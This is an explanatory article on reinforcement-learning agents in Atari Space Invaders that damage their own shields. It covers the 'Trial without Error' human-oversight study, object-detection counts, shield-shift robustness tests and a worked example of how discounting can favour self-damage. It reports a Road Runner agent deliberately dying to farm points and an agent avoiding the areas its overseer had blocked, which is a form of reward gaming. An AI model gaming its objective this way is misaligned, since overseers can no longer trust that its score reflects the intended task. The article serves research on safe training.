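# Agents That Shoot Their Own Shields: Self-Harmful Actions in Game-Playing Reinforcement Learning

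## The game, the learner and the origin of the example

In the video game Space Invaders, the player moves a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen while rows of aliens descend from above. Between them stand a few destructible shields that block enemy fire. If the player fires from directly beneath an intact shield, the shot hits the underside and destroys part of it. The shot kills no aliens and earns no points, and it leaves the cannon with slightly less cover.

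Human players also shoot their own shields, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose. Programs that learn the game by trial and error do it many times, and *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used these shots as a test case for AI safety research. A shield shot, meaning a player's shot that hits the player's own shield, is easy to see and count, so it is a convenient small example of an agent damaging what protects it. It is harder to tell whether the shot harms the agent, because that depends on the rules of the game and how the agent learns.

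### The rules of the Atari version

Researchers use the version that Atari published in 1980 for its Atari 2600 home console. It has 36 aliens instead of the 55 in the 1978 arcade original, and three shields instead of four. The player starts with three lives and loses one whenever an alien's shot hits the cannon. The game ends when the lives run out or the aliens reach the ground.

Players score points by destroying aliens, and those in the back rows are worth more, according to the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders*, the documentation for the research version of the game. A command ship that occasionally crosses the top of the screen is worth 200 points, according to Atari Archive's *Space Invaders*, a history of the cartridge. Players lose no points when a shield is damaged and earn none for keeping it intact. Losing a life doesn't reduce the score either; the player only misses the points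 they would still have earned with that life.

At each moment the player has six possible actions: do nothing, fire, move right, move left, move right while firing, and move left while firing. Three of the six include a shot, so a program that picked actions at random would press the fire button half the time. With probability 0.25, the current research version repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen, so an agent that fires in the open and then moves under a shield may fire again without choosing to.

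The cannon can normally have only one shot in the air. (Atari Archive mentions an unofficial way to get two, which is to hold down the reset switch while turning the console on.) If a shot passes between the shields, the cannon can't fire again until that shot hits an alien or leaves the screen, but if it hits a shield, the cannon can fire again almost at once. Shooting a shield therefore wastes little time, so any serious harm to the player must come from the damage to the shield.

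In the arcade game, the aliens' fire erodes the shields from above and the player's own fire does so from below. Repeated fire at one spot opens a narrow gap through which the player can hit aliens and, as Raspberry Pi's *Coding Space Invaders’ disintegrating shields* points out, the aliens can hit the player. The Atari version shares this feature, since Saunders and colleagues mention the same gap as a possible strategy there.

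How much cover a shield gives depends on the settings. A switch on the console sets the width of the cannon, and only the slim cannon fits neatly under a shield. The cartridge also offers variants of the game. In *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ten of these variants in turn. They describe the basic one as having static shields and predictable alien fire. In the next variant the shields slide back and forth, so the cannon has no reliable place to hide. A hole in a shield presumably matters less there, but the rules alone are not enough to confirm this.

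### State, action, reward and return

Reinforcement learning treats a game as a loop. At each step, the agent (the program that plays) receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied this loop to seven Atari games, including Space Invaders, and Saunders and colleagues used much the same setup.

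The state consists of the last four screen images, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single image would not show, for instance, whether a shot is moving up or down. The action is one of the six, and the reward is the change in the score. The only other thing the agent receives is a signal that play has ended; Mnih and colleagues gave their network no information about any particular game. At the start of training, then, nothing marks the pixels of a shield as the agent's own or as protection.

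An agent that looked only at the next reward would play badly, so the quantity it learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones reduced:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. Saunders and colleagues set it to 0.99, as did Hu and colleagues eight years later. The Saunders agent chose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second at the console's 60 frames a second. A reward 100 choices away, a little under seven seconds, is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰ in the return, which leaves about 37 per cent of its value.

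A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. Learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return. Shooting the shield brings a reward of 0, the same as standing still. It lowers the return only if the agent later misses points because an alien hits the cannon through the hole, or because the cannon has to dodge when it could have been firing.

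### Learning from the score

Deep Q-learning, the method of Mnih and colleagues, works with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. With the true values in hand, the agent could simply take the action with the highest one. It does not have them and must estimate them from play. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and finds itself in state s′. It then computes a target,

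y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the six actions a′ open to it in the new state. If play has ended, the target is r alone. The old estimate then moves a small way, fixed by a learning rate α, towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ y − Q(s, a) ]

There are far too many possible screens to store these values in a table, so a neural network takes the images as input and outputs six estimates, one per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate. The program keeps its most recent million steps in memory and trains on random samples from them. Saunders and colleagues used Double DQN, a refinement in which one copy of the network selects the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces the tendency to overestimate values.

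Assume for simplicity that the shot hits the shield within one step. The reward is 0, so the formula gives a target of 0.99 times the value of the best action in a state with a chipped shield. For standing still, the target is 0.99 times the value of the best action in a state with an intact shield. The targets differ only to the extent that the network already assigns the chipped state a lower value, and at first it has no basis for doing so. The agent must first be hit through holes in the shield, and repeated updates must then carry the lower value back to the moment of the shot. Experiments are needed to show how long this takes in practice, or whether it happens at all.

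Saunders and colleagues treated the loss of a life as the end of play for the purposes of learning. The learning target after a fatal hit therefore includes no future points, even though the score on the screen does not fall. This gives the learner an incentive to stay alive and, indirectly, to keep whatever helps the cannon survive.

Policy-gradient methods instead train the network to output a probability for each of the six actions. Training raises an action's probability when the return that followed it was better than expected and lowers it when the return was worse. In A3C and PPO, two widely used policy-gradient methods, the expected return comes from a second estimate, that of the state's value. Hu and colleagues trained their Space Invaders agents with PPO, while Saunders and colleagues used Double DQN for Space Invaders and A3C for two other games. A policy gradient can credit a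 shot into a shield with points that later, better shots earned, until enough repetitions average out such coincidences.

Both kinds of agent must also try actions they do not currently rate best, or they would never discover better ones. A policy-gradient agent does this by sampling actions from its own probabilities. A Q-learning agent usually takes a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. In the Space Invaders runs of Saunders and colleagues, ε was 1 for the first 25,000 steps, fell steadily to 0.01 by step 1,250,000 and stayed there. The agent therefore fired at random during the first 25,000 steps, wherever the cannon was.

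Reward clipping replaces every reward in training with +1, 0 or −1 according to its sign. Mnih and colleagues introduced it so that the same settings would work across games whose scores differ greatly in scale. They acknowledged that the agent can then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In Space Invaders, an alien from the front row, an alien from the back row and the 200-point command ship all count as +1. Saunders and colleagues also clipped rewards in this game, so their agent learned to maximise something closer to the number of targets destroyed than to the score.

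### Where the example comes from

Saunders and his co-authors, at Oxford and Stanford, used Space Invaders to study whether an agent can learn a task without a single catastrophic mistake if a human watches and intervenes until a classifier trained on the human's decisions takes over. To test this safely, they needed catastrophes in a harmless setting, but Atari games have none. They remark that researchers do not mind if their agents die millions of times while mastering a game.

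The researchers stipulated which outcomes counted as catastrophes in each game. In the tennis-like game Pong, the catastrophe was letting the agent's paddle come close to the bottom of the screen. In Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote, it was dying on the first level. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own barriers, or shields. The researchers wanted mistakes that could still be averted by a change of course at the last moment, so that the human overseer would need to recognise the danger but would not need skill at the game. Shooting a shield meets that condition very well, because the overseer can see that the cannon is under the shield and that the agent is about to fire, and can then substitute another action.

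An agent without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games. Saunders and colleagues report this figure to show that avoiding catastrophes altogether is not trivial, and it is sufficient for that purpose. But it is a running total over training, including the early period when the agent acted at random, so it cannot be used to infer how many of the shots a trained agent would still fire.

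"Catastrophe" was the researchers' label and not a rule of the game, which lets a player shoot away all three shields and go on collecting points. In the shorter conference version, also titled *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) call the catastrophes "artificially defined". The longer paper defines a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, and explicitly distinguishes it from a merely sub-optimal one. An action can be catastrophic in this sense without harming the agent, so the label doesn't show how much harm the shots did.

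### When damage is self-harm

A self-harmful action lowers the agent's own expected future score or survival by more than it gains, compared with the best available alternative. If score is the measure, then relative to that alternative, let G be the immediate points the action adds and L the amount by which it lowers the expected later score. The action is self-harmful if L is greater than both zero and G.

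Whether a shot is self-harmful depends on how it compares with an alternative. If a shot into the shield scores nothing and the hole lowers the expected later score by 20 points compared with stepping aside first, the shot is self-harmful. If the same shot completes a slit through which the cannon goes on to earn 60 points more than it otherwise would have, the later score rises on balance and the shot is not self-harmful, even though the shield is just as badly damaged. A missed shot at an alien is not self-harmful either, because it forgoes points but leaves the agent's later prospects intact.

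Damage to one's own protection can therefore fit any of three descriptions, and the games that Saunders and colleagues chose happen to illustrate each.

Agents in Road Runner learn to die at a precise moment that sends them back to repeat part of the first level. They lose a life but increase their score, because they collect more points there than they would on the second level.

**The damage lowers the agent's score, but the agent has not learned this.** In a footnote, Saunders and colleagues write that Space Invaders does give an incentive to avoid the catastrophes, but that their agents do not become good enough to learn this. The explanation is plausible and fits what we would expect from the update formula, but they offer it only in passing, and the count of shots does not test it.

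**The damage makes no difference.** According to the same footnote, ordinary Pong gives the agent no incentive to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. An agent that goes there loses nothing, whatever the overseer thinks. The equivalent in Space Invaders would be shooting a shield that the cannon will never again use for cover.

The boundaries between these cases are not firm, because the value of an alternative depends on how well the agent plays afterwards. Dying in Road Runner benefits an agent that is poor at the second level, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different one would do better) and add that a human player would never get stuck in it. Something similar probably holds for shields. An agent that never learned to shelter gains little from an intact shield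 and so loses little by shooting it, while an agent that hides well could lose a lot. Whether a given shield shot is self-harmful therefore depends on whose later play the comparison assumes. The figure of more than ten thousand is compatible with any mixture of the three cases, since it shows only where the shots landed, not what the agent could have expected if it hadn't fired.

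## Counting shots at the shield and judging whether they do harm

An experimenter needs a rate with a clear denominator to measure how often a trained agent fires into its own cover. It is much harder to measure how much these shots harm the agent, because the experimenter has to compare games that differ only in the state of the shields.

### From a total to a rate

Saunders and colleagues ran their Space Invaders agent for 2.5 million steps. If their total of more than ten thousand shield shots covers the whole run, the agent hit a shield at least once every 250 steps on average, or about every 17 seconds of play. Calculating what share of the agent's shots hit shields would require knowing how many shots it fired.

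A better count starts from a frozen agent. The experimenter stops the training, holds the exploration rate at a small fixed value and records every frame of play. For each of the player's shots, a program notes where the shot ended: on an alien or the command ship, at the top of the screen, or in a shield. If K of N shots ended in a shield over E episodes (complete games), two rates follow:

shield shots per shot fired = K / N

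shield shots per episode = K / E

An agent that learns to survive twice as long will roughly double its shield shots per episode without changing its habits. The rate per shot avoids this problem, but it falls if the agent merely fires more often in the open, which leaves the rate per episode unchanged. Neither rate distinguishes an agent that holds its fire under a shield from one that never goes there. To tell them apart, the program must also record how many steps the cannon spent under a shield and ready to fire, and the fraction of those steps on which it fired.

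These numbers mean little without a baseline. A random agent is a natural choice because it fires regardless of its position, but its cannon jitters near the starting place while a trained agent's does not, so the two may spend very different amounts of time under the shields. A closer comparison is the share of shots that would have hit a shield if the trained agent had followed the same path but fired at random moments. If the actual share is clearly lower, the agent has learned something about when to hold its fire. If the two shares are equal, the shields probably play no part in its decision to shoot.

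Human players are the other obvious comparison, but the result depends heavily on which humans are chosen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) had 128 people each play one of 15 Atari games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, the Space Invaders group averaged 238 points. A random agent scored 138, and the professional game tester whom researchers usually cite as the human standard scored 1,669. People who barely outscore a random agent may well shoot their own shields about as often as it does. The paper reports scores rather than shield shots, but the study's software logged every player's actions and observations, so the shots could be counted without recruiting new players.

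### Detecting the shields and the shots

To count shots over thousands of games, a program has to find the objects on the screen. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lists the objects in an Atari game at every moment, with the category, position, size and colour of each. It can find them in the picture using colour filters and rules about position, because most Atari objects have a few fixed colours and keep to certain parts of the screen. It can also read them from the console's 128 bytes of working memory. To learn what each byte holds, the researchers tracked the objects in the picture while people and programs played, looked for bytes that varied along with them, and altered bytes one at a time to see what moved. The memory method is about 50 times faster on average, so it suits a long count better.

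The researchers checked the memory method against the picture method over 500 frames of play, once with a random agent and once with a trained deep Q-learning agent (DQN). They counted an object as correctly detected if the two methods' positions for its centre were within five pixels of each other. Precision is the share of objects on the memory method's list that the picture method also found. Recall is the share of objects in the picture that appear on the memory method's list. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

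| Object | Agent playing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | random | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Shield | DQN | 100 | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| Bullet | random | 33.5 | 66.1 | 44.5 |
| Bullet | DQN | 31.9 | 64.1 | 42.6 |

Delfosse and colleagues also report a single F1 of 96.9 for the whole game. The many aliens, which both methods find easily, presumably outweigh the few bullets in that figure, so a reader who relied on it would not suspect a problem with the shots.

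The scores measure agreement between two methods, and either can be wrong. The memory method keeps track of objects that blink, and it may go on listing objects while the picture freezes after the player dies, so some of the unmatched bullets may be real shots that the screen briefly did not show. As a rough estimate, if the picture is always right, the memory method lists about two bullets for every real one (64.1 divided by 31.9) when the DQN agent is playing. It also misses more than a third of the real ones, so a naive count could be too high or too low.

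The misses are a bigger problem here than the overall miss rate suggests, because the program misses a larger share of shield shots than of other shots, which makes K / N too low. A shot in the open crosses most of the screen and appears in many frames, so a program that misses it in one frame will catch it in another. A shot from directly beneath a shield appears in very few frames. If the program misses 36 per cent of bullets in each frame, independently of the other frames, it will completely miss 36 per cent of the shots that last one frame, 13 per cent of those that last two and 5 per cent of those that last three.

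OCAtari puts the player's shots and the aliens' shots in one category, so the program has to follow each bullet over at least two frames to see whether it is rising or falling. OCAtari also describes a shield by its position and outer size, which stay the same when a shot opens a hole in the middle.

The last complication suggests a way around the others. The player's shots damage a shield from below, so the program can detect them by comparing the shield's pixels from one frame to the next. If pixels vanish from the underside just after the cannon fired from beneath it, the program counts a shield shot, even if it never detected the bullet. A person can then watch a random sample of clips to estimate how many hits the program missed or counted by mistake. Comparisons between agents are safer than absolute counts, because recall for bullets hardly differed between the random agent and the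 trained one.

### The slit

Even an accurate count would not show that the agent is making a mistake, because it may be cutting a slit in the shield to fire through from cover. Each of these shots looks exactly like a careless one.

Saunders and colleagues write that their agent did not appear to use this strategy, and that preventing it did not harm performance. Both observations are some evidence, but neither is conclusive.

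The first is an impression, without figures or a stated criterion. A criterion would not be hard to supply, since a record of where each shot struck would distinguish cutting a slit from careless shooting. Someone cutting a slit fires repeatedly into the same narrow column of a shield, and later shots from that position pass through and hit aliens, whereas careless shots scatter across the shield's width with no particular result.

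The second remark depends on which agent the researchers used for comparison. In discussing their results, they compared the blocked agent's performance with that of an agent that was penalised for every shield shot but remained free to fire. Both agents had reason to leave the shields alone, so comparing them cannot show how many points cutting slits would have earned. That requires a comparison with an agent that was neither blocked nor penalised. Saunders and colleagues trained such an agent and report its shield shots, but they do not compare its score with the blocked agent's.

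At four frames per step, the 2017 agent trained on about 10 million frames, while most of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had trained on 200 million. An agent has to fire several unrewarded shots to make a slit before the slit brings any reward, so an agent with little training is the least likely to discover it. The 2017 agent probably did shoot its shield out of carelessness, but that doesn't mean a stronger agent would do so for the same reason.

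### What a shield is worth to a policy

To decide between the readings, one needs a measure of what the damage does. Take a situation s in the middle of a game and a copy s* that differs only in that one shield has a hole in it. Let V(s) be the return to expect if a given policy plays on from s. The value of the undamaged part of the shield to that policy is

W = V(s) − V(s*)

If W is positive, the policy does better with the shield intact, and if W is zero, the damage makes no difference. If W is negative, the policy does better with the hole, as it would with a finished slit.

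If a shot into the shield earns nothing, lands within one step and changes nothing else, it lowers the expected return by γ × W compared with standing still. If a third action, such as stepping aside and shooting an alien, is better than standing still, the shot is worse than that action by more than γ × W, but only γ × W comes from the damage. The discount factor shrinks losses that come late in the game, so it helps to also compute the same difference for the final score.

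W belongs to the shield and the policy together. To a first approximation it is a product:

W ≈ (added chance of losing a life because of the hole) × (return that the policy would have earned with that life)

An agent that wanders about the screen may seldom be under a shield when an alien's shot comes down. A hole in the shield might raise its chance of losing a life by one percentage point, and a life might be worth 40 points to it. The hole then lowers its expected score by 0.4 points, which no experiment of ordinary size would detect. For an agent that plays well and waits under cover between attacks, the same hole might raise the risk by 15 percentage points and a life might be worth 600 points, so the hole lowers its expected score by 90 points. (These numbers are invented.) A skilled agent does not always have a large W, however. An agent so good at dodging that it never needs cover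 would lose a lot with each life, but the hole would add almost nothing to its risk.

W also depends on how damaged the shield already is. The first chip in a thick shield may not weaken its protection, while the last chip before shots break through may do a lot of harm. An average over all shield shots would hide this difference, so the experimenter should measure W at several stages of damage.

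### Three tests

One way to test whether shield shots do harm is to block them and compare scores. With a frozen agent, a program can remove the fire command from any action that would send a shot into a shield and leave the movement unchanged. If the score rises, the shots were hurting this agent's score, and if it falls, they were probably helping. Saunders and colleagues instead blocked such shots from the start of training. Their experiment shows how well an agent can learn to play without shield shots, but not how much those shots hurt an agent that already fires them, since the two agents may differ in everything else they learned.

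A more direct test estimates W itself. The experimenter saves situations from the agent's own play, preferably ones in which it was about to fire into a shield, and makes a copy of each with the shield damaged. One way to do this is with OCAtari's functions for reading and overwriting the console's memory. The agent then plays on from both versions many times, and the average difference in return is the estimate. This test comes closest to the definition because the two versions start out differing only in the shield.

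The simplest test is to delete the shields and see whether the agent's score changes. Deleting them removes the agent's cover but also opens up lines of fire, because the shields stop the player's own shots. These two effects could cancel, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the shields were worthless to the agent or that shooting them did no harm. If the score falls, the agent may be playing badly only because the picture is unfamiliar, since it has probably seen few screens without any shields.

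### Moving the shields by a few pixels

Blüml and colleagues have shown how serious that last problem is. Their software, HackAtari, changes Atari games while they run by overwriting values in the console's memory, because the games' source code is proprietary. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and most of the variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The researchers took agents that they or others had trained on the original games and tested them on the variations without further training. They argue that if a person copes with a variation and the agent does not, the agent had learned to pick the right actions for the wrong reasons.

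For Space Invaders, they moved all three shields to the right by one or three pixels, a change they say people often do not notice. The table gives the mean of the middle half of the scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. i-DQN and M-DQN are refinements of deep Q-learning, and IMPALA is a policy-gradient method designed for training on many machines at once.

| Player | Original game | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
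|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 (2,305–7,020) | 1,314 (949–2,302) | 475 (322–684) |
| i-DQN | 3,225 (2,222–4,798) | 3,853 (2,041–6,291) | 1,037 (864–1,454) |
| M-DQN | 6,183 (3,195–10,738) | 2,863 (1,983–6,178) | 820 (578–1,344) |
| PPO | 1,406 (1,179–1,668) | 1,533 (1,320–1,725) | 1,158 (919–1,385) |
| IMPALA | 11,514 (5,439–19,878) | 10,415 (6,222–15,419) | 8,252 (4,306–13,849) |
| Random agent | 138 (115–169) | 118 (92–148) | 126 (96–160) |
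| People | 238 (148–338) | – | 287 (175–436) |

A three-pixel shift cut the three Q-learning agents' scores by 68 to 89 per cent, and their confidence intervals before and after the shift do not overlap. PPO and IMPALA also scored lower, but their intervals overlap so much that the drop could be chance. A one-pixel shift made a clear difference only to DQN, and even its intervals almost touch. The human players did no worse.

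Moving the shields three pixels to the right hardly changed the cover they gave. Each shield was as wide and as thick as before, and a cannon that moved three pixels with it was just as safe. Loss of protection therefore cannot explain why DQN's score fell from over 4,000 points to under 500. The shift did change where the shields stood on the screen, so an agent that had learned to use a shield's edge as a landmark, for instance to judge where to stop or when to fire, would now stop and fire in slightly wrong places. The result suggests that the agent uses the shields as reference marks for its movements, whether or not they also protect it.

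The agent may still have been using the shields as cover. It might have learned to hide at one exact spot on the screen without attending to where the shield is. After the shift, part of the cannon would stick out, and the agent would lose lives because it relied on a shield it had located badly. Or it might have learned to fire from just beside a shield, and its shots would now hit the edge. Counting shield shots in both versions of the game would help distinguish these explanations. If the share of shots that hit shields jumps after the shift, the agent is aiming by screen position. If that share stays level while the cannon takes more hits, the agent was more likely hiding at a fixed spot.

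Blüml and colleagues also tested six agents that received maps or lists of objects instead of the plain picture. One scored 1,557 points in the original game and 1,555 after the three-pixel shift. Three others lost between 29 and 48 per cent of their score, with intervals that do not overlap, and the remaining two played the original game so poorly that their results are hard to interpret. Information about objects evidently does not solve the problem by itself, but at least one agent learned to play without depending on the exact position of the shields.

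In the deletion test, a fall in the score is not enough to show that the agent needed the shields for cover. DQN lost most of its points when the shields moved by three pixels and still gave cover, so a similar loss after deletion could come from the unfamiliar screen alone. The experimenter should run both versions and measure how much more the agent loses when the shields disappear than when they move. Another option is to train a new agent on the game without shields. This removes the unfamiliarity, but it measures how much shields help compared with an agent that has had time to adapt to their absence.

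HackAtari already has settings that remove the left, middle or right shield, or all of them, but the score tables cover only the two small shifts. Another setting removes the shields but also stops the aliens from firing, so it cannot be used to isolate the value of cover.

### How many games the tests need

Scores in Space Invaders vary widely from one game to the next. Blüml and colleagues evaluated each agent over 30 episodes per version, and DQN's confidence interval in the original game is still more than 4,700 points wide. That is precise enough to detect the loss of most of a score, but a few careless shots are more likely to reduce it by something like 5 per cent. To measure an effect that small, the interval would have to shrink to about 5 per cent either side of the mean. This would take close to 4,000 episodes if the interval's width falls with the square root of the number of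 episodes, as it normally does. Tests that start from saved situations need fewer episodes, because both versions begin from the same position and much of the variation cancels.

Faster software would help. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 45 Atari games rewritten from scratch to run on graphics processors. A PPO agent can complete 100 million training steps with this software in under an hour. A program can also copy and edit the complete state of a game, including the source of its randomness, which is almost ideal for the saved-state test. Two copies could start with the same aliens and random numbers and differ only in a hole in one shield.

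*JAXtari* can modify a game at two points. Changes made before the program builds the game can alter its rules, such as how an object behaves or what reward an action earns. Changes made after every step adjust the state directly, for example by moving an object or hiding a variable. In Space Invaders, a rule change could let the player's shots pass through the shields while the aliens' shots still erode them, and a change to the state could restore the shields after every step. If an agent scored no better with indestructible shields, it would have little to gain from sparing them.

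So far this is only a possibility. Delfosse and colleagues evaluated agents on 15 of the games, but not Space Invaders. The shooting games they chose were Asteroids, Beam Rider, Gravitar, Phoenix and Seaquest. They also aimed to make the games about as hard to learn as the originals, not to copy them exactly. An agent trained on the Atari cartridge may not play the rewritten version well, so an experimenter would have to train agents on the new version and could not assume that their W matches that of agents trained on the original.

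### When the count is zero

Some agents will fire no shots into a shield during a test, particularly after someone has tried to cure them of it. A zero is easy to over-read. Let p be the true probability that a shot is a shield shot, and suppose that the shots are independent. The probability of seeing none in n shots is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is the one for which this expression equals 0.05. For small p the solution is approximately

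p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If none of an agent's 3,000 shots hits a shield, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate of shield shots is 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that fires 200 shots per episode could still hit a shield once every five episodes.

The standard error, which researchers usually print beside an average, does not reflect this uncertainty. Saunders and colleagues report a catastrophe rate of 0 with a standard error of 0 for one version of their Pong agent. The standard error is based on how much the observed results vary, so it is 0 when every result is 0. The upper bound of 3 / n is more informative because it depends on how long the researchers looked.

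Even that bound is too low if the shots are not independent, and shots within one episode rarely are. An agent that has settled into a safe position may fire a hundred harmless shots in a row. Counting episodes instead of shots is more cautious. Seeing no shield shots in 30 episodes is still consistent with a true rate of nearly one episode in ten. Missed detections raise the bound further. If the program detects only 64 per cent of shield shots, the bound for 3,000 shots rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

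The formula also assumes that the test covers the situations that matter. In Space Invaders the cannon starts at the left of the screen. Saunders and colleagues found that when a human overseer stopped the agent from shooting the left shield, the agent began staying to its left, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. A count of shield shots over those episodes would have been at or near zero, but only because the agent had found a place with no shield overhead. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples under the middle and right shields would take 70 hours of human labelling, so they instead alternated between episodes that began at the left, in the centre and at the right.

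Anyone who counts shield shots should do the same and report each shield separately. The usual ways of varying Atari tests are not enough. Blüml and colleagues, for example, began each episode with up to 30 idle actions, which changes the aliens' position but not the cannon's. Saunders and colleagues went back to the normal start on the left once the human had finished labelling, so the zero shield shots they report for their overseen agent come from games that began there.

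## How the score and the discount make damage pay

Damaging a shield doesn't lower the score directly, so an agent's only reason to spare one is the later points it protects. Those points count in full toward the final score but usually count for much less in training, because the harm arrives late and the discount factor shrinks it. Reward clipping and the handling of lost lives distort it further. As a result, the training objective can favour destroying a shield even when this lowers the final score.

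### The harm comes late and by chance

When the agent shoots an alien, it gets the reward almost immediately. When it shoots a hole in its own shield, hundreds of decisions, nearly all of them irrelevant, may pass before it gets hit because of that hole, and in many games it never does. To learn that the hole is harmful, the agent has to detect a small difference in average outcomes among lives that vary a great deal for other reasons.

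*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes the same difficulty in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The best plan is to open a gap at the side and send the ball above the wall, where it scores quickly. But every bounce breaks a brick wherever the player aims, so the aim doesn't affect the next reward, and the true values of the available actions are almost equal.

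When two actions have nearly equal values, small errors in the agent's estimates can reverse its choice. Suppose the true values are 2 and 3. An agent that estimates them at 0 and 1 still picks the better action. If an update raises the first estimate to 2 and leaves the second at 1, the estimates are more accurate overall, but the agent now picks the worse action. Chipping a shield and stepping aside are probably nearly tied in this way, at least while the shield is still thick.

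### A worked example

Discounting can do more than blur the comparison. The numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody has measured them in the game.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of r = 0.05 per decision while it is alive, or one alien every 20 decisions. At each decision it risks death with probability p, which is 0.002 with the shield and 0.004 without it. Death ends the training episode, and the shield never recovers once it is broken. Let V be the expected return. The agent collects r now, survives with probability 1 − p, and then faces the same prospects one step later:

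V = r + γ(1 − p)V

Solving for V gives

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99, V is 4.17 with the shield and 3.58 without it, so the shield is worth 0.59. Suppose breaking the shield lets the agent hit one extra alien ten decisions later. That alien adds 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 to the return, or 0.87 if we include the small chance that the agent dies first. Both figures are more than the 0.59 the agent loses, so it breaks the shield.

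Without discounting, the agent loses far more from the same trade than it gains. At 15 decisions a second, it survives for an average of 500 decisions (about 33 seconds) with the shield and 250 (about 17 seconds) without it. It can expect to hit 25 aliens with the shield and 12.5 without it, so it gives up 12.5 hits to gain one.

| Discount factor | Value with shield | Value without | Worth of the shield | Gain from the extra alien | Better choice |
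|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.17 | 3.58 | 0.59 | 0.90 | break |
| 0.995 | 7.15 | 5.57 | 1.59 | 0.95 | keep |
| 0.999 | 16.68 | 10.01 | 6.67 | 0.99 | keep |
| 1 (no discount) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 | keep |

The extra alien is worth more than the shield only when the discount factor is below about 0.9926. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of the extra alien, which is ten decisions away, by only 10 per cent, but it reduces the value of the shield by 95 per cent. The shield loses more because it mostly helps the agent stay alive until much later, and a reward 250 decisions away keeps only 8 per cent of its value.

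If we measure harm by the final score, breaking the shield in this example is self-harmful. An agent that had learned its values perfectly at γ = 0.99 would still do it every time, so more training would make a learning agent do it more consistently. Saunders and colleagues gave a different explanation in their footnote, that their agents did not become good enough to learn the incentive to spare the shields. Which explanation fits real agents depends on the actual risks and gains.

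The example depends on the extra alien, however. If breaking the shield brings nothing, the value of breaking it falls to 3.58, compared with 4.17 for keeping it, and keeping it is better at any discount factor above 0. Discounting alone therefore cannot make a pointless shot worthwhile, but it can make the loss very small. If it takes 20 shots to destroy the shield and each does an equal share of the harm, one shot lowers the value of the agent's position by 0.03, which is less than 1 per cent. An agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily miss that.

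### Why researchers keep the discount

The obvious remedy is a discount factor closer to 1. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers generally compare agents by their undiscounted scores. Discounting therefore gives the agent a different objective from the one they judge it by. He recommends that papers state the discount factors used in training and evaluation.

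But agents often learn better with an objective that differs from the one they are meant to maximize. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a chain of nine positions. An agent starts in the middle and moves left or right. Each step left gives a reward of −1, each step right gives a small positive reward, and reaching the right-hand end gives a further 9. The task gives no reason to prefer earlier rewards, but after 5,000 steps of training, agents with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 did better than those with lower or higher ones. A higher discount factor makes the learner estimate a longer and noisier sum of future rewards.

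Similarly, Atari agents generally reach higher undiscounted scores when they maximise the discounted return, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) notes that deep Q-learning often becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. The paper's modified algorithm can work with any γ. Large values clearly helped in Skiing, Private Eye and Venture, but not in every game, because the agent then had to predict distant rewards that were often irrelevant to the task.

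*Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports that 0.99 was for some time the highest discount factor that allowed stable learning across all the games. The paper added a term to the training loss that made it possible to use 0.999, which extended the agent's effective planning horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. In the worked example, this change would raise the shield's value from 0.59 to 6.67 if the agent learned the true values, but a longer horizon makes them harder to learn.

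### What a lost life costs

In the examples so far, death ends the training episode, so the agent adds nothing more to its return. Whoever sets up the training chooses this rule, and it has a large effect on how much a shield is worth.

Atari games rarely give negative rewards. Roderick and colleagues mention Pong as an exception, since the player receives −1 when the opponent scores. In Space Invaders the reward at the moment of death is 0, so how much dying lowers the learning target depends on which later rewards the target includes.

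In one common set-up the training episode continues until the game is over. After a fatal hit, the target then includes the value of the next life. Let Vₖ be the expected return with k lives left, counting the present one, and suppose that a new life begins at once and a broken shield stays broken. Then

Vₖ = r + γ[(1 − p)Vₖ + p Vₖ₋₁], with V₀ = 0

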